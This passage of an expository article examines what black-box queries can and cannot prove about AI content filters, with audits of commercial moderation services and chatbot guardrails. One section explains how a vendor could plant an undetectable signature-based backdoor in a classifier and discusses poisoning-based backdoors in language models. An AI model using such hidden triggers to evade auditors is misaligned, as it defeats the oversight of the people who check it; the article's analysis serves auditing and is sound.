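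A surrogate built from one account's queries would also miss the invented filter's exemption, but its fidelity would barely fall. If the exempt client accounts for 2 per cent of all messages and the filter would otherwise block 1 per cent of that client's messages, a surrogate that is right about everything else still agrees with the filter on 99.98 per cent of all messages.

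## What no affordable number of queries can rule out

A single query can prove that a filter makes mistakes. If the filter blocks "Where is my parcel?", the auditor has found a mistake, and a million correct decisions on other messages would not change that. Proving that the filter makes no mistakes is much harder, because that claim covers every message anyone could type. Logicians call the first claim existential and the second universal.

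The substitution argument's second premise is that affordable queries cover the inputs that matter. This is easy to defend for a customer with a complaint, who needs only one example. It is harder to defend for a certificate that the filter singles out no individual, because that claim must hold for everyone.

An auditor can prove a universal claim by queries alone if the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. A filter that checks only a five-digit postcode has 100,000 possible inputs, so an auditor sending one query a second would finish in little more than a day. But there are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of twenty lower-case letters. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take more than 600 billion years.

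### The rule of three

An auditor who can't try everything can test a random sample and work out how common errors could still be. Suppose she draws *n* messages at random from ordinary traffic, and the filter handles all of them correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. She looks for the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

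(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Any higher error rate would make the clean run less likely, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, for samples of more than 30 patients, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a surgeon has done 300 operations without a particular complication, its risk could still be 1 per cent.

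If an auditor sends 3,000 queries and finds no errors, that puts the filter's error rate below about one in a thousand. If the filter handles a million messages a day, that still allows up to 1,000 errors a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, or one error a day, the auditor needs 3 million queries without an error. Sending them may be cheap, but someone also has to check whether each answer was right. At ten seconds per message, that takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

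The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three as too pessimistic when used as an estimate, especially when people combine several risks and the pessimism accumulates. If one filter has handled 3,000 queries without a failure and another has handled 300, the second has a bound ten times as high because the auditor has less evidence about it, but it may be just as good.

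Engineers met the same problem long before AI filters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that the software in an aircraft or a nuclear plant was reliable enough. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. Under their model of complete ignorance, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

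*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without failure has only a 50 per cent chance of lasting as long again. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years.

If we count messages instead of hours, a filter that has handled 3,000 messages correctly has an even chance of handling the next 3,000 correctly. Its chance of getting through a day of a million messages without an error is about 0.3 per cent. An auditor can be more optimistic if she knows something about the filter that she didn't learn from the 3,000 messages.

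Correcting errors as they turn up helps less and less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testers found and fixed faults. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing. Common faults tend to appear early and rare ones later. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A safety filter with a long list of rarely used rules could easily have the same problem.

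A correction can also introduce a new error. The auditor can count 3 million clean queries of the old version as evidence for the new one only if she has reason to believe the edit added no errors, and she would usually get that reason by reading what the vendor changed.

### Traffic the sample leaves out

Like a fidelity score, the rule of three applies only to the kind of traffic the auditor sampled. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that software tests predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They add that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

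Suppose a fault in the invented filter's abuse classifier makes it block every message in Polish. One customer message in 10,000 is in Polish, so the overall error rate from this fault is 0.01 per cent. A random sample of 3,000 messages has a 74 per cent chance of containing none in Polish. In that case, the auditor would correctly report an error rate below 0.1 per cent. But if a shop in Warsaw relied on her report, the filter would block messages from nearly all its customers.

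Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version of this. Let ε be the share of troublesome inputs in the test traffic, δ their share in actual use, *L* the difference between the error rates on troublesome and other inputs, and *m* the number of random queries. In the worst case, any method of estimating the error rate in actual use will be wrong by an average of at least

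(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>

For the shop in Warsaw, ε is 0.0001 and both δ and *L* are 1. With 3,000 queries, the formula gives about 19 percentage points. Better statistics can't fix this, because a sample with no Polish messages gives the same answers whether the filter blocks all Polish messages or none.

The auditor can avoid the problem by testing Polish separately, and the first few messages would expose the fault. She can do the same for every language, trade and age group she thinks of, but she may not think of every group that matters. A random sample of last month's traffic also contains very little about next month's news or about a client who hasn't signed up yet.

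### Looking for one hidden name

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find the blocked name in the invented filter. If one customer message in a million contains the name, the auditor needs about 3 million random messages for a 95 per cent chance that at least one contains it. She can use fewer queries if she has a list of candidate names.

Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains a certain name, and the name is on a list of 10 million. If a tester sends 10,000 of these names one at a time, her chance of finding it is 0.1 per cent. But she can put 1,000 names in each message, so 10,000 messages cover the entire list. When the filter blocks one of them, she can find the name in about ten more queries by repeatedly halving the set of names it could be.

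The search would be messier in practice. The chatbot may not accept messages of 1,000 names, and if the limit were 100, she would need 100,000 messages. Some surnames may also be on the blocklist, or the classifier may give a long list of names a high score, and she would have to investigate each of these blocks separately. Still, this is a feasible way to search for a rule that ordinary sampling would probably miss.

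Now suppose the filter blocks a message only if it contains two particular names. Ten million names form about 50 trillion pairs. A message with 1,000 names contains 499,500 pairs, so the auditor needs at least

50,000,000,000,000 / 499,500 ≈ 100 million

messages to cover them all. At one a second, that is more than three years. She can't quite reach this minimum by any simple scheme, because some pairs will appear in more than one message. If she divides the list into 20,000 groups of 500 names and sends every possible combination of two groups, she needs about 200 million messages.

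For a rule that requires three names, the minimum is about a trillion messages. In general, covering every combination of *r* names from a list of *N*, with *k* names in each message, takes at least about (*N*/*k*)<sup>*r*</sup> messages. Each extra name in the rule multiplies the minimum by *N*/*k*, which is 10,000 in this example.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help much here. Until the filter blocks something, every answer is "allowed", and the auditor learns only that those messages don't trigger it. Srivastava proves that if the triggering inputs are chosen at random and make up a share ε of all inputs, the probability that *m* queries hit one is at most *m*ε, however the auditor chooses them. The halving search is fast because it starts with a message that the filter has already blocked.

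The search with 1,000 names per message also depends on how the filter matches names. If the filter blocks a name only when the message contains nothing else, all 10,000 messages will go through, and the auditor will have to send up to 10 million names one at a time. Unless she already knows that the filter looks for single names anywhere in a message, she can't conclude from 10,000 unblocked messages that no name on her list triggers a block.

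### The names that stopped ChatGPT

The invented example resembles a case from late 2024, when ChatGPT broke off its replies at the name "David Mayer" and at several others, including Jonathan Zittrain. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found by testing that the name of another law professor, Jonathan Turley, caused the same error. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) listed these three names along with Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

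People could find the names without searching through 10 million of them, by guessing likely ones from public disputes and checking each guess with a single question. Willison notes that many of the six names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. In 2023, ChatGPT made false claims about Hood, an Australian mayor.

These queries proved that particular names were on the list, but nobody outside OpenAI could show that there were only six. A name not linked to a public dispute would have been much harder to guess, and people seem to have found even "David Mayer" by chance.

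According to Willison, the problem affected only the consumer ChatGPT apps, not OpenAI's API, the service developers use. An auditor could have sent all six names through the API, got normal answers and concluded that OpenAI blocked none of them.

OpenAI's explanations didn't settle the question either. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the company first said that ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people "to protect their privacy", and only later blamed a mistaken flag. Users saw the same error message in both cases, so they could not tell from it whether a block was a deliberate privacy rule or a mistake. Another article in the database reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the company did not comment on individual cases, so outsiders could not learn which of the other names it had meant to block.

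### Moore's indistinguishable machines

In 1956 Edward Moore proved that no finite set of tests can identify a completely unknown machine. His theorem covers deterministic machines with a finite number of states, where the current state and the next input determine what happens. For any such machine and any finite set of experiments, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart.

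Such a machine is easy to construct for a filter. Suppose the longest message an auditor has tested has 5,000 characters. A second filter could make the same decisions on messages up to that length and block all longer ones. It would need extra states to count the characters, but it would have given the same results on all her tests. Testing a message of 5,001 characters can rule out this filter, but not one that starts blocking at 5,002.

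Moore's machines behave differently from each other on some message the auditor hasn't sent, whereas the two "fraud" lists make the same decision on every possible message.

Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that observations can put a lower bound on the number of states a machine has, but never an upper bound. An auditor who stops finding new states may have found them all, or she may have tried the wrong continuations.

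The theorem applies only if the auditor knows nothing in advance about the size of the machine. It also doesn't establish how likely the alternatives are, and few vendors would have a reason to block every message over 5,000 characters. Fields points out that scientists can still build useful models from finite observations, but can't treat those observations as proof that a model is complete. A buyer who wants to predict next week's blocks can accept that limit, but a certificate that the filter has no hidden rule requires such proof.

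### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Under Moore's theorem, an auditor might still find a hidden rule by sending one more well-chosen message. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest vendor could make even this practically impossible. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's decision on any input by altering that input slightly.

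Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The vendor takes an ordinary classifier and adds a program that checks part of the input for a valid signature. When the program finds one, it replaces the classifier's decision with the key holder's choice. On every other input, the altered classifier behaves exactly like the original.

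An auditor would have to forge a valid signature and submit it to notice the backdoor by querying. She could compare the altered classifier with the original and still fail to find an input on which they differ. Even if she obtained several messages that used the backdoor, they would not help her make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

An auditor can search for a hidden name by listing names that people might have and testing each one, but querying is far less likely to find the backdoor. In a simpler version of the construction, the backdoor opens only if an input satisfies *n* secret conditions, each of which has an even chance of holding. With 128 conditions, the chance that a given input opens it is 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. A bound of one error in a million is useless against such a rule, because the people who hold the key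 can trigger it whenever they like.

The result assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Cryptographers generally assume that they do, but nobody has proved it. The result also assumes that the input has room for a signature and that the auditor can only make queries and has realistic computing power, since someone with unlimited time could try every signature. The theorem shows what a vendor could do under these conditions and gives no evidence that any vendor has done it.

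Reading the classifier's code could reveal the program that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it in this construction. They also give constructions that efficient algorithms cannot detect even with full access to the model's weights and training data. Those cover only certain simple networks built on random features, and they rely on more specific assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues present them as a proof of concept, which leaves open whether anyone could do the same to the large models in modern filters.

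Some kinds of backdoor can't have this protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. To install a trigger, the attacker needs a training procedure that can learn it from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the trigger too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

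This is reassuring for some purposes, but it helps little when an auditor is limited to queries. Kaneko's defender can read the model's weights and already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. A vendor that builds its own filter can also write an exemption directly into the code, as the invented vendor did in step 2, rather than introduce it through training labels.

### When testing can be complete

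The strongest reply to these results is that auditors usually know something about the filter. If they know a limit on its size or the form of its rules, a finite number of queries can sometimes prove a universal claim. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) notes that in general no test suite can distinguish a given machine from all others, but a test suite can distinguish it from all others up to a chosen size.

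Engineers have a standard way to build such a suite, called the W-method. The tester starts with a specification, a finite-state description of how the system should behave, and assumes that the real system has at most *k* more states. Each test joins three pieces of text:

1. an opening that takes the specification to one of its states;
2. up to *k* + 1 characters of any kind;
3. an ending that helps to tell states apart.

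The tester tries every combination of these pieces, using the openings and endings to check that the expected states are there, and the characters in the middle to check the steps between them and any paths through extra states. If the system passes every test and the assumption about its size is right, it agrees with the specification on all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a four-state machine that reads only the letters *a* and *b* and accepts a string if its second-to-last letter is *a*. Combining four openings, two endings and at most one letter in between gives 14 different test strings. Any machine with no more than four states that passes all 14 tests will correctly accept or reject every string of *a*s and *b*s, however long.

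The method also works on the simplified seventeen-state card-number rule. If the auditor knows that the filter treats all digits alike and all other characters alike, she needs seventeen openings, one for each length from zero to sixteen digits, and sixteen endings, one for each length from zero to fifteen digits. The number of combinations then depends on how many extra states the filter might have.

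| What the auditor knows | Extra states allowed | Combinations to test |
|---|---|---|
| Only digits and non-digits matter | 0 | 816 |
| Only digits and non-digits matter | 10 | about 1.1 million |
| Only digits and non-digits matter | 20 | about 1.1 billion |
| Any of 150,000 characters might matter | 0 | about 41 million |
| Any of 150,000 characters might matter | 1 | about 6 trillion |

Some combinations produce the same message, so the auditor can send somewhat fewer messages than there are combinations. Even so, a complete test takes few messages when she knows a lot about the filter and quickly becomes impractical when she knows less.

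She also needs to know what kind of system she is testing. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that for some classes of system, the W-method and similar methods lose their guarantee unless testers use a stricter standard for telling states apart. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to some nondeterministic machines, but the tester still has to know that the system is one of these.

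A published limit on a filter's rules, such as Amazon's maximum of three words per entry, may still leave too many possible entries to test. If every entry were a single word from a vocabulary of 50,000, an auditor could check them all in 50 messages of 1,000 words each. But that vocabulary allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a 1,000-word message contains only 998 of them, so she would need at least 125 billion messages to check every phrase.

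For a large neural classifier, a bound on the number of states would be far too high to be useful. An auditor can still copy a simple classifier completely from its scores if she knows it computes a weighted sum.

Queries alone can't supply this knowledge, since they never put an upper limit on the number of states a machine has. The auditor could try to infer it from the vendor's record. Littlewood and Strigini use a simple model of this idea, in which every product made by some method has the same unknown chance of success. An observer who starts with no knowledge of that chance and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts should expect the next product to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a vendor's last eight filters had no hidden rules, the model gives a 90 per cent chance that the ninth has none. That may satisfy a buyer, but it is far too low to certify the filter, and somebody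 would have had to establish that the first eight had no hidden rules.

The auditor can learn more specific facts about the filter only by inspecting it or from the vendor's warranty. A vendor might promise in a contract that its filter blocks only names on a list and checks each name separately. If the promise were true, the auditor's 10,000 messages would cover all 10 million candidates. A single message blocked for a combination of two names would prove the promise false, but she would probably never find one by querying.

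An inspector could check the promise by reading the filter code that applies the name list, without seeing the list itself. Once she had confirmed that the code looks for one name at a time, anywhere in a message, the 10,000 queries could show that this step blocks none of the 10 million names.

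## What query audits of content moderation services have found

Even if auditors can't certify a filter by querying it, they can measure how often it errs on a chosen set of messages. Researchers have done this with several commercial moderation services. Like OpenAI's, these services score comments for abuse and usually let customers decide what to block.

### Five services and four sets of comments

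For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They took their texts from four public datasets in which hateful texts were already labeled. Civil Comments contains long comments, and HateXplain contains short, openly abusive posts. The other two, SBIC and ToxiGen, contain a lot of implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs. SBIC's texts come from social media, while a language model wrote many of ToxiGen's.

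The table shows each service's over-blocking rate followed by its under-blocking rate, in per cent, taking the datasets' labels as the standard.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
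| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

Google's service flagged nearly all the hateful texts in Civil Comments but also more than half of the harmless ones. Perspective flagged almost none of the harmless texts in ToxiGen but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Every service flagged over 40 per cent of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

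The error rates reported for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen are probably wrong. Half of the dataset is hateful, so error rates of 5.6 and 33.2 per cent would give an accuracy of about 81 per cent, but Hartmann and colleagues report 70.3 per cent. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier workshop paper on the audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, gives an over-blocking rate of 33.2 per cent and an under-blocking rate of 56.0 per cent, which doesn't fit that accuracy either. Rates of 3.32 and 56.0 per cent would fit, so somebody may have misplaced a decimal point. If so, OpenAI's service missed more than half of ToxiGen's hateful sentences.

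This part of the study accomplished one of the four tasks an audit may have, estimating error rates. The estimates apply to these datasets and to the spring and summer of 2024, when the researchers ran the tests twice and got consistent results.

### Swapping one word

Error rates also differed by the group a text was about. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 of them were hateful. This doesn't prove that the service reacts to the word "Jewish", because the sentences might have something else in common, or the labellers might have been more lenient with them.

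To isolate the effect of a word, Hartmann and colleagues changed it and left the rest of the sentence alone. They turned "Being Jewish is fun" into "Being Christian is fun", for example, and compared the scores. For each pair they calculated

gap = score with the majority group's term − score with the minority group's term

Averaged over the services, the Christian sentence scored 0.36 and the Jewish one 0.40, a gap of −0.04. A negative gap means the services scored the sentence with the minority term as more hateful. The researchers tested 34 pairs of terms in 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. Most minority terms raised the scores, but some lowered them. For example, "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, while "Being White is fun" scored 0.33. The word "gay" had an average gap of −0.24, one of the clearest effects in the study.

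If changing one term in a sentence changes its score, that is good evidence that the service relies on the term, because nothing else in the sentence has changed. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's labels, and an auditor can make it without having seen the vendor's policy. Thousands of such pairs can establish a regularity, whereas one pair shows the effect for only one sentence.

The method assumes that the two terms are otherwise equivalent, which is not always true. "Straight" has several meanings, and "abled" is a much rarer word than "disabled". A sentence can also repeat a stereotype about one group and make no sense about another. A gap in scores may not affect any decisions, because scores of 0.36 and 0.40 lead to different outcomes only if a customer's threshold lies between them.

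In the swaps, "Muslim" did not score much higher than "Christian" on Google's service, although the researchers had expected it to because the service had flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims. A possible explanation is that some of Google's sixteen categories are just topics, such as "Religion & belief" and "Health". Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories they considered relevant. If these included topics, a harmless sentence about Judaism would count as a false alarm because Google had correctly labeled it as being about religion. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would then make little difference, since both are religious. This would also fit with Google's over-blocking being worst for texts about Jewish and disabled people. However, the researchers say that the over-blocking persisted when they tried other combinations of categories. In the workshop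 paper, they add that they can't entirely rule out an error of their own.

Their last experiment examined which words led the services to misclassify sentences. They hid different words in each misclassified sentence, recorded how the score changed, and used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to work out how much each word had mattered. This took more than a million queries, and the requests to two slow services ran for two weeks. Words like "gay" and "Muslim" often made the services more likely to classify harmless sentences as hateful, while "lucky", "brave" and "health" made them more likely to classify hateful sentences as harmless. A customer could use these patterns to guess how a service will treat a new comment, but the accuracy of such guesses is unknown because the researchers did not build a surrogate or measure fidelity.

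### Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod, a tool for streamers on the live-streaming platform Twitch, holds suspicious chat messages until a moderator allows or rejects them. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited it with more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. The researchers created channels that only they could see. One program sent the comments, a second recorded which of them appeared in the chat, and a third collected AutoMod's notices about the messages it held. These notices name a category, such as racism, and quote the offending words, so the researchers had slightly more than black-box access.

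With its filters for discrimination and slurs at the strictest level, AutoMod let through 78 per cent of the hateful messages. On a dataset of implicit hate from Twitter, it let through 94 per cent. It did better with harmless messages, letting through 84 per cent.

A term-swapping test showed that Twitch's AutoMod relied heavily on slurs. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The messages were already hateful, so the swap changed their wording far more than it changed whether they broke Twitch's rules.

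Twitch's published guidelines allow sensitive words when people clearly use them in an empowering way or as terms of endearment. To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, the researchers had a language model write positive or educational sentences using 20 sensitive words and phrases they had chosen, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest.

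The same filter blocked 16 per cent of harmless messages in one test and nearly all the harmless messages in another. Both results can be right, because the first test used a broad mixture of messages and the second used only sentences built around words likely to trigger the filter. A streamer whose viewers often talk about gay rights would probably see a rate between the two.

The researchers also ran several small experiments to find out what affects AutoMod's decisions. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages. It blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless messages, so it seems to evaluate each message separately. It caught 5.3 per cent of implicit hate at the lowest working filter level and 6.4 per cent at the highest, so streamers could not have fixed the problem by choosing a stricter setting.

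Some messages never appeared in the chat, and AutoMod sent no notice about them. Most contained particular slurs, and the researchers concluded that Twitch runs an undocumented word filter before AutoMod. This filter appears to protect some groups much more than others. With AutoMod's race and religion filter off, the undocumented filter accounted for 37.4 per cent of the hate against Black people that Twitch caught, but only 6.1 per cent of the hate it caught against Jewish people.

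The audit estimated error rates and partly identified the rules. It revealed a component that Twitch had not described, but not the list of words in it. Its counterexamples show that nobody could truthfully certify that AutoMod follows the guidelines' exception for empowering speech, though the audit itself certified nothing. Getting the counterexamples was laborious because Twitch kept banning the researchers' programs, even though the programs stayed within its limit on message rates. The researchers had to create 30 accounts.

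### Two meanings of fairness

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested moderation services from Google, OpenAI and Clarifai, along with Perspective. They found that Google's service treated different groups most evenly and OpenAI's least evenly. Hartmann and colleagues had come to almost the opposite conclusion about these two services, and OpenAI's had seemed the least biased of all in their term-swapping tests.

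The studies measured different things. One of Achara and Chhabra's two measures was demographic parity, which compares how often a filter flags comments about each group, whether or not the flags are correct. If 30 per cent of the comments about one group and 10 per cent of those about another are abusive, a perfect filter would show a difference of 20 percentage points. A filter that blocked everything or decided by coin toss would show no difference. Achara and Chhabra used random decisions as their example of a fair but useless filter, and Google's service scored close to that example on this measure. They also found that Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the others did, which is consistent with the over-blocking found in the other audit.

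The second measure tried to correct for this by comparing only comments that another classifier rated as similarly positive or negative about the group they described. The results still depended on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 improved some of the fairness results and worsened others.

The researchers also tested robustness, meaning whether a filter makes the same decision when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Translating a sentence into German and back rarely changed a decision. Paraphrases by a language model changed many decisions, most often from unsafe to safe. Some of those changes were correct: when the researchers read 300 paraphrases of harmful comments, they judged that 35 had become harmless.

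This study did less to establish error rates than the other two. Demographic parity compares blocking rates, and a difference between those rates doesn't show which decisions were mistakes.

### Tests of AI guardrails in 2026

More recent audits cover filters made for chatbots. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including ordinary language models instructed to act as filters. Its main test of user messages contained 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The best filter, Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, caught 94.9 per cent of the harmful requests and blocked none of the harmless ones, though by the rule of three it could still block up to 1 per cent of similar harmless messages.

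These results look far better than AutoMod's, but the test was much easier because Waibl and colleagues included only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. On another benchmark, *TRACE* (2026), 18 guardrail models differed widely in how much harmless content they blocked and how much unsafe content they missed. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, wrongly blocked 9.11 per cent of harmless prompts, while a related PolyGuard model had wrongly blocked less than 1 per cent in the easier test. The two versions may differ in quality, but the choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap.

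A test set can also favour one model by accident. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from the company Mistral scored well above the others, catching about 97 per cent of the harmful requests. A model derived from one of Mistral's had written some of those requests, and the researchers suspected that the small model was detecting the related model's style. They had the machine-written requests paraphrased, and the Mistral model's score fell to 94 per cent while the other scores barely changed.

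Something similar may have happened with Amazon's excellent results on Civil Comments. Hartmann and colleagues suggest in their workshop paper that Amazon had probably trained its service on that data. Perspective also did very well on Civil Comments, which its developer, Jigsaw, had published, and considerably worse on other datasets. Outsiders can't check which texts a vendor used for training, so they can't tell how much of a good score comes from training on the same dataset.

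Like the earlier audits, *BELLS-O* and *TRACE* estimate error rates on particular test sets. They don't attempt to recover any vendor's rules.

### Different causes for the same result

The evidence that moderation services react to words for groups of people is strong. It is much harder to find out why they do. Imagine three filters that all block "Being gay is great" and allow "Being straight is great":

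- The first has "gay" on a word list.
- The second is a classifier that learned from examples in which "gay" was mostly an insult. It scores the sentences at 0.75 and 0.30, and its threshold is 0.7.
- The third is a classifier that scores them almost equally, at 0.38 and 0.33, but its vendor has set a very low threshold of 0.35.

To fix them, the first vendor could delete a word, the second would have to retrain its classifier, and the third could raise the threshold.

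More queries can sometimes narrow down the causes, for example by ruling out a simple word list. Scores help more, because an auditor can use them to check whether any threshold would have worked. Hartmann and colleagues report how often each service gave a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one. For Perspective on ToxiGen, the figure was 82.9 per cent, although the service missed 75.4 per cent of the hate. It ranked the texts fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. For Google on HateXplain, the figure was 52.2 per cent, hardly better than chance, so moving the threshold could only have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

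If the cause is in the classifier itself, queries can't reveal how it got there. An engineer might have raised the weight of "gay" by hand, or the training data might have had the same effect, and the two classifiers would give every sentence the same score. Hartmann and colleagues suspect the training data, though their evidence is circumstantial. They found that 85 per cent of the sentences in HateXplain that contain the neutral minority terms from their swapping test are labelled hateful. A classifier trained on such data could easily learn to treat the terms themselves as signs of hate. But this only shows how the bias could have arisen, since the vendors haven't said what data they used.

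When auditors test a complete chatbot, its responses have even more possible causes. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) describes three layers of safety in such products, including the training of the model itself. When the Centre put the same request to four popular chatbots, Claude refused every version, Gemini supplied harmful content, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. Users can't always tell which layer produced these differences.

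### Errors against an unseen policy

An auditor who can't read the vendor's policy has to let labellers decide which blocks were mistakes. If they call 1,000 messages harmless and the filter blocks 100 of them, she reports an over-blocking rate of 10 per cent. But suppose the policy forbids swearing, and 80 of the 1,000 messages contain swear words, all of which the filter blocked. The filter then made only 20 mistakes among the 920 messages the policy allows, a rate of 2.2 per cent.

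In *BELLS-O*, the commercial filter Lakera Guard flagged 81.9 per cent of the harmless requests phrased like attempts to trick a chatbot. Waibl and colleagues counted these flags as errors because they labelled requests by intent. A vendor that wanted to stop anything resembling an attack, whatever its purpose, could count the same flags as successes.

Labellers also disagree with each other. Two members of Hartmann's team reread a sample of the services' apparent mistakes. Of the codes they assigned to OpenAI's apparent over-blocking, 10 per cent were for sentences they judged hateful after all, and another 13 per cent were for cases where they were unsure about the sentence or about what had gone wrong. The two readers agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

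Researchers have to reduce such disagreements to a yes or a no. For their main figures on SBIC, Shukla and colleagues counted a message as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. A message that offended two of three annotators counted as harmless, and blocking it counted as an error by AutoMod. When they used a looser definition of hate, AutoMod caught an even smaller share of hateful messages. For ToxiGen, they selected messages partly by another classifier's output, so their result for that dataset partly measures how well AutoMod agrees with that classifier.

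The labellers may also have information that the filter lacks. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. They tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 posts labelled by people from the relevant communities. Across all the posts, the systems' agreement with the majority of labellers ranged from slightly below chance to 0.3 on the same scale. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. But the labellers were asked a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group", whereas a moderation service usually receives only the text, so this missing information may explain some of the disagreement.

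Chance and Chang could compare several of the systems with their published policies. LlamaGuard 3, a filter model from Meta, has a policy against content that demeans or dehumanizes people. They argue that under this policy it shouldn't flag reclaimed slurs, but it often did. Google's ShieldGemma reads its policy as part of each query, so they could also test a change to the policy. When they added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The new sentence therefore made the model more lenient in general as well as more accurate. Many reclaimed uses also got high scores for hate and harassment from OpenAI's service, but its threshold is secret, so Chance and Chang couldn't tell whether OpenAI would consider those scores mistakes.

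Some services may have no vendor policy on blocking to compare audit results with. Google tells customers not to rely on its scores for accuracy and accepts no responsibility for business decisions based on them, so each customer has to set its own standard.

### Why users may not need the rules

A filter's decisions affect users whatever the reasons for them, so audits of those decisions matter even though a vendor could dismiss any unwelcome one by saying that the auditors had misunderstood its policy. If AutoMod holds back a message saying that LGBTQ people should live freely, the viewer who wrote it has to wait for a moderator's approval whether a word list or a classifier was responsible. If a hateful message gets through, the people it insults can read it even if the vendor's policy forbids such messages.

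The main findings of these audits therefore do not depend on seeing the services' rules. Amazon's service flagged far fewer harmless comments in Civil Comments than Google's did under the researchers' settings, and AutoMod blocked all 110 messages once they contained slurs. A newspaper choosing a service could learn from such results. It can also avoid the problem of the unseen policy by having its editors label a few thousand of its readers' comments under its own rules, so that they know exactly what counts as an error. It can then send the comments to each service, preferably through the same interface it will use later, since a product's API and website may behave differently.

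A secret policy does not excuse a harmful decision. If a vendor replied that its policy forbids "Being gay is great", the auditors would have to withdraw their claim that the filter had malfunctioned, but the person who typed the sentence would still have a complaint about the policy.

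## Whether auditors and users face the same filter

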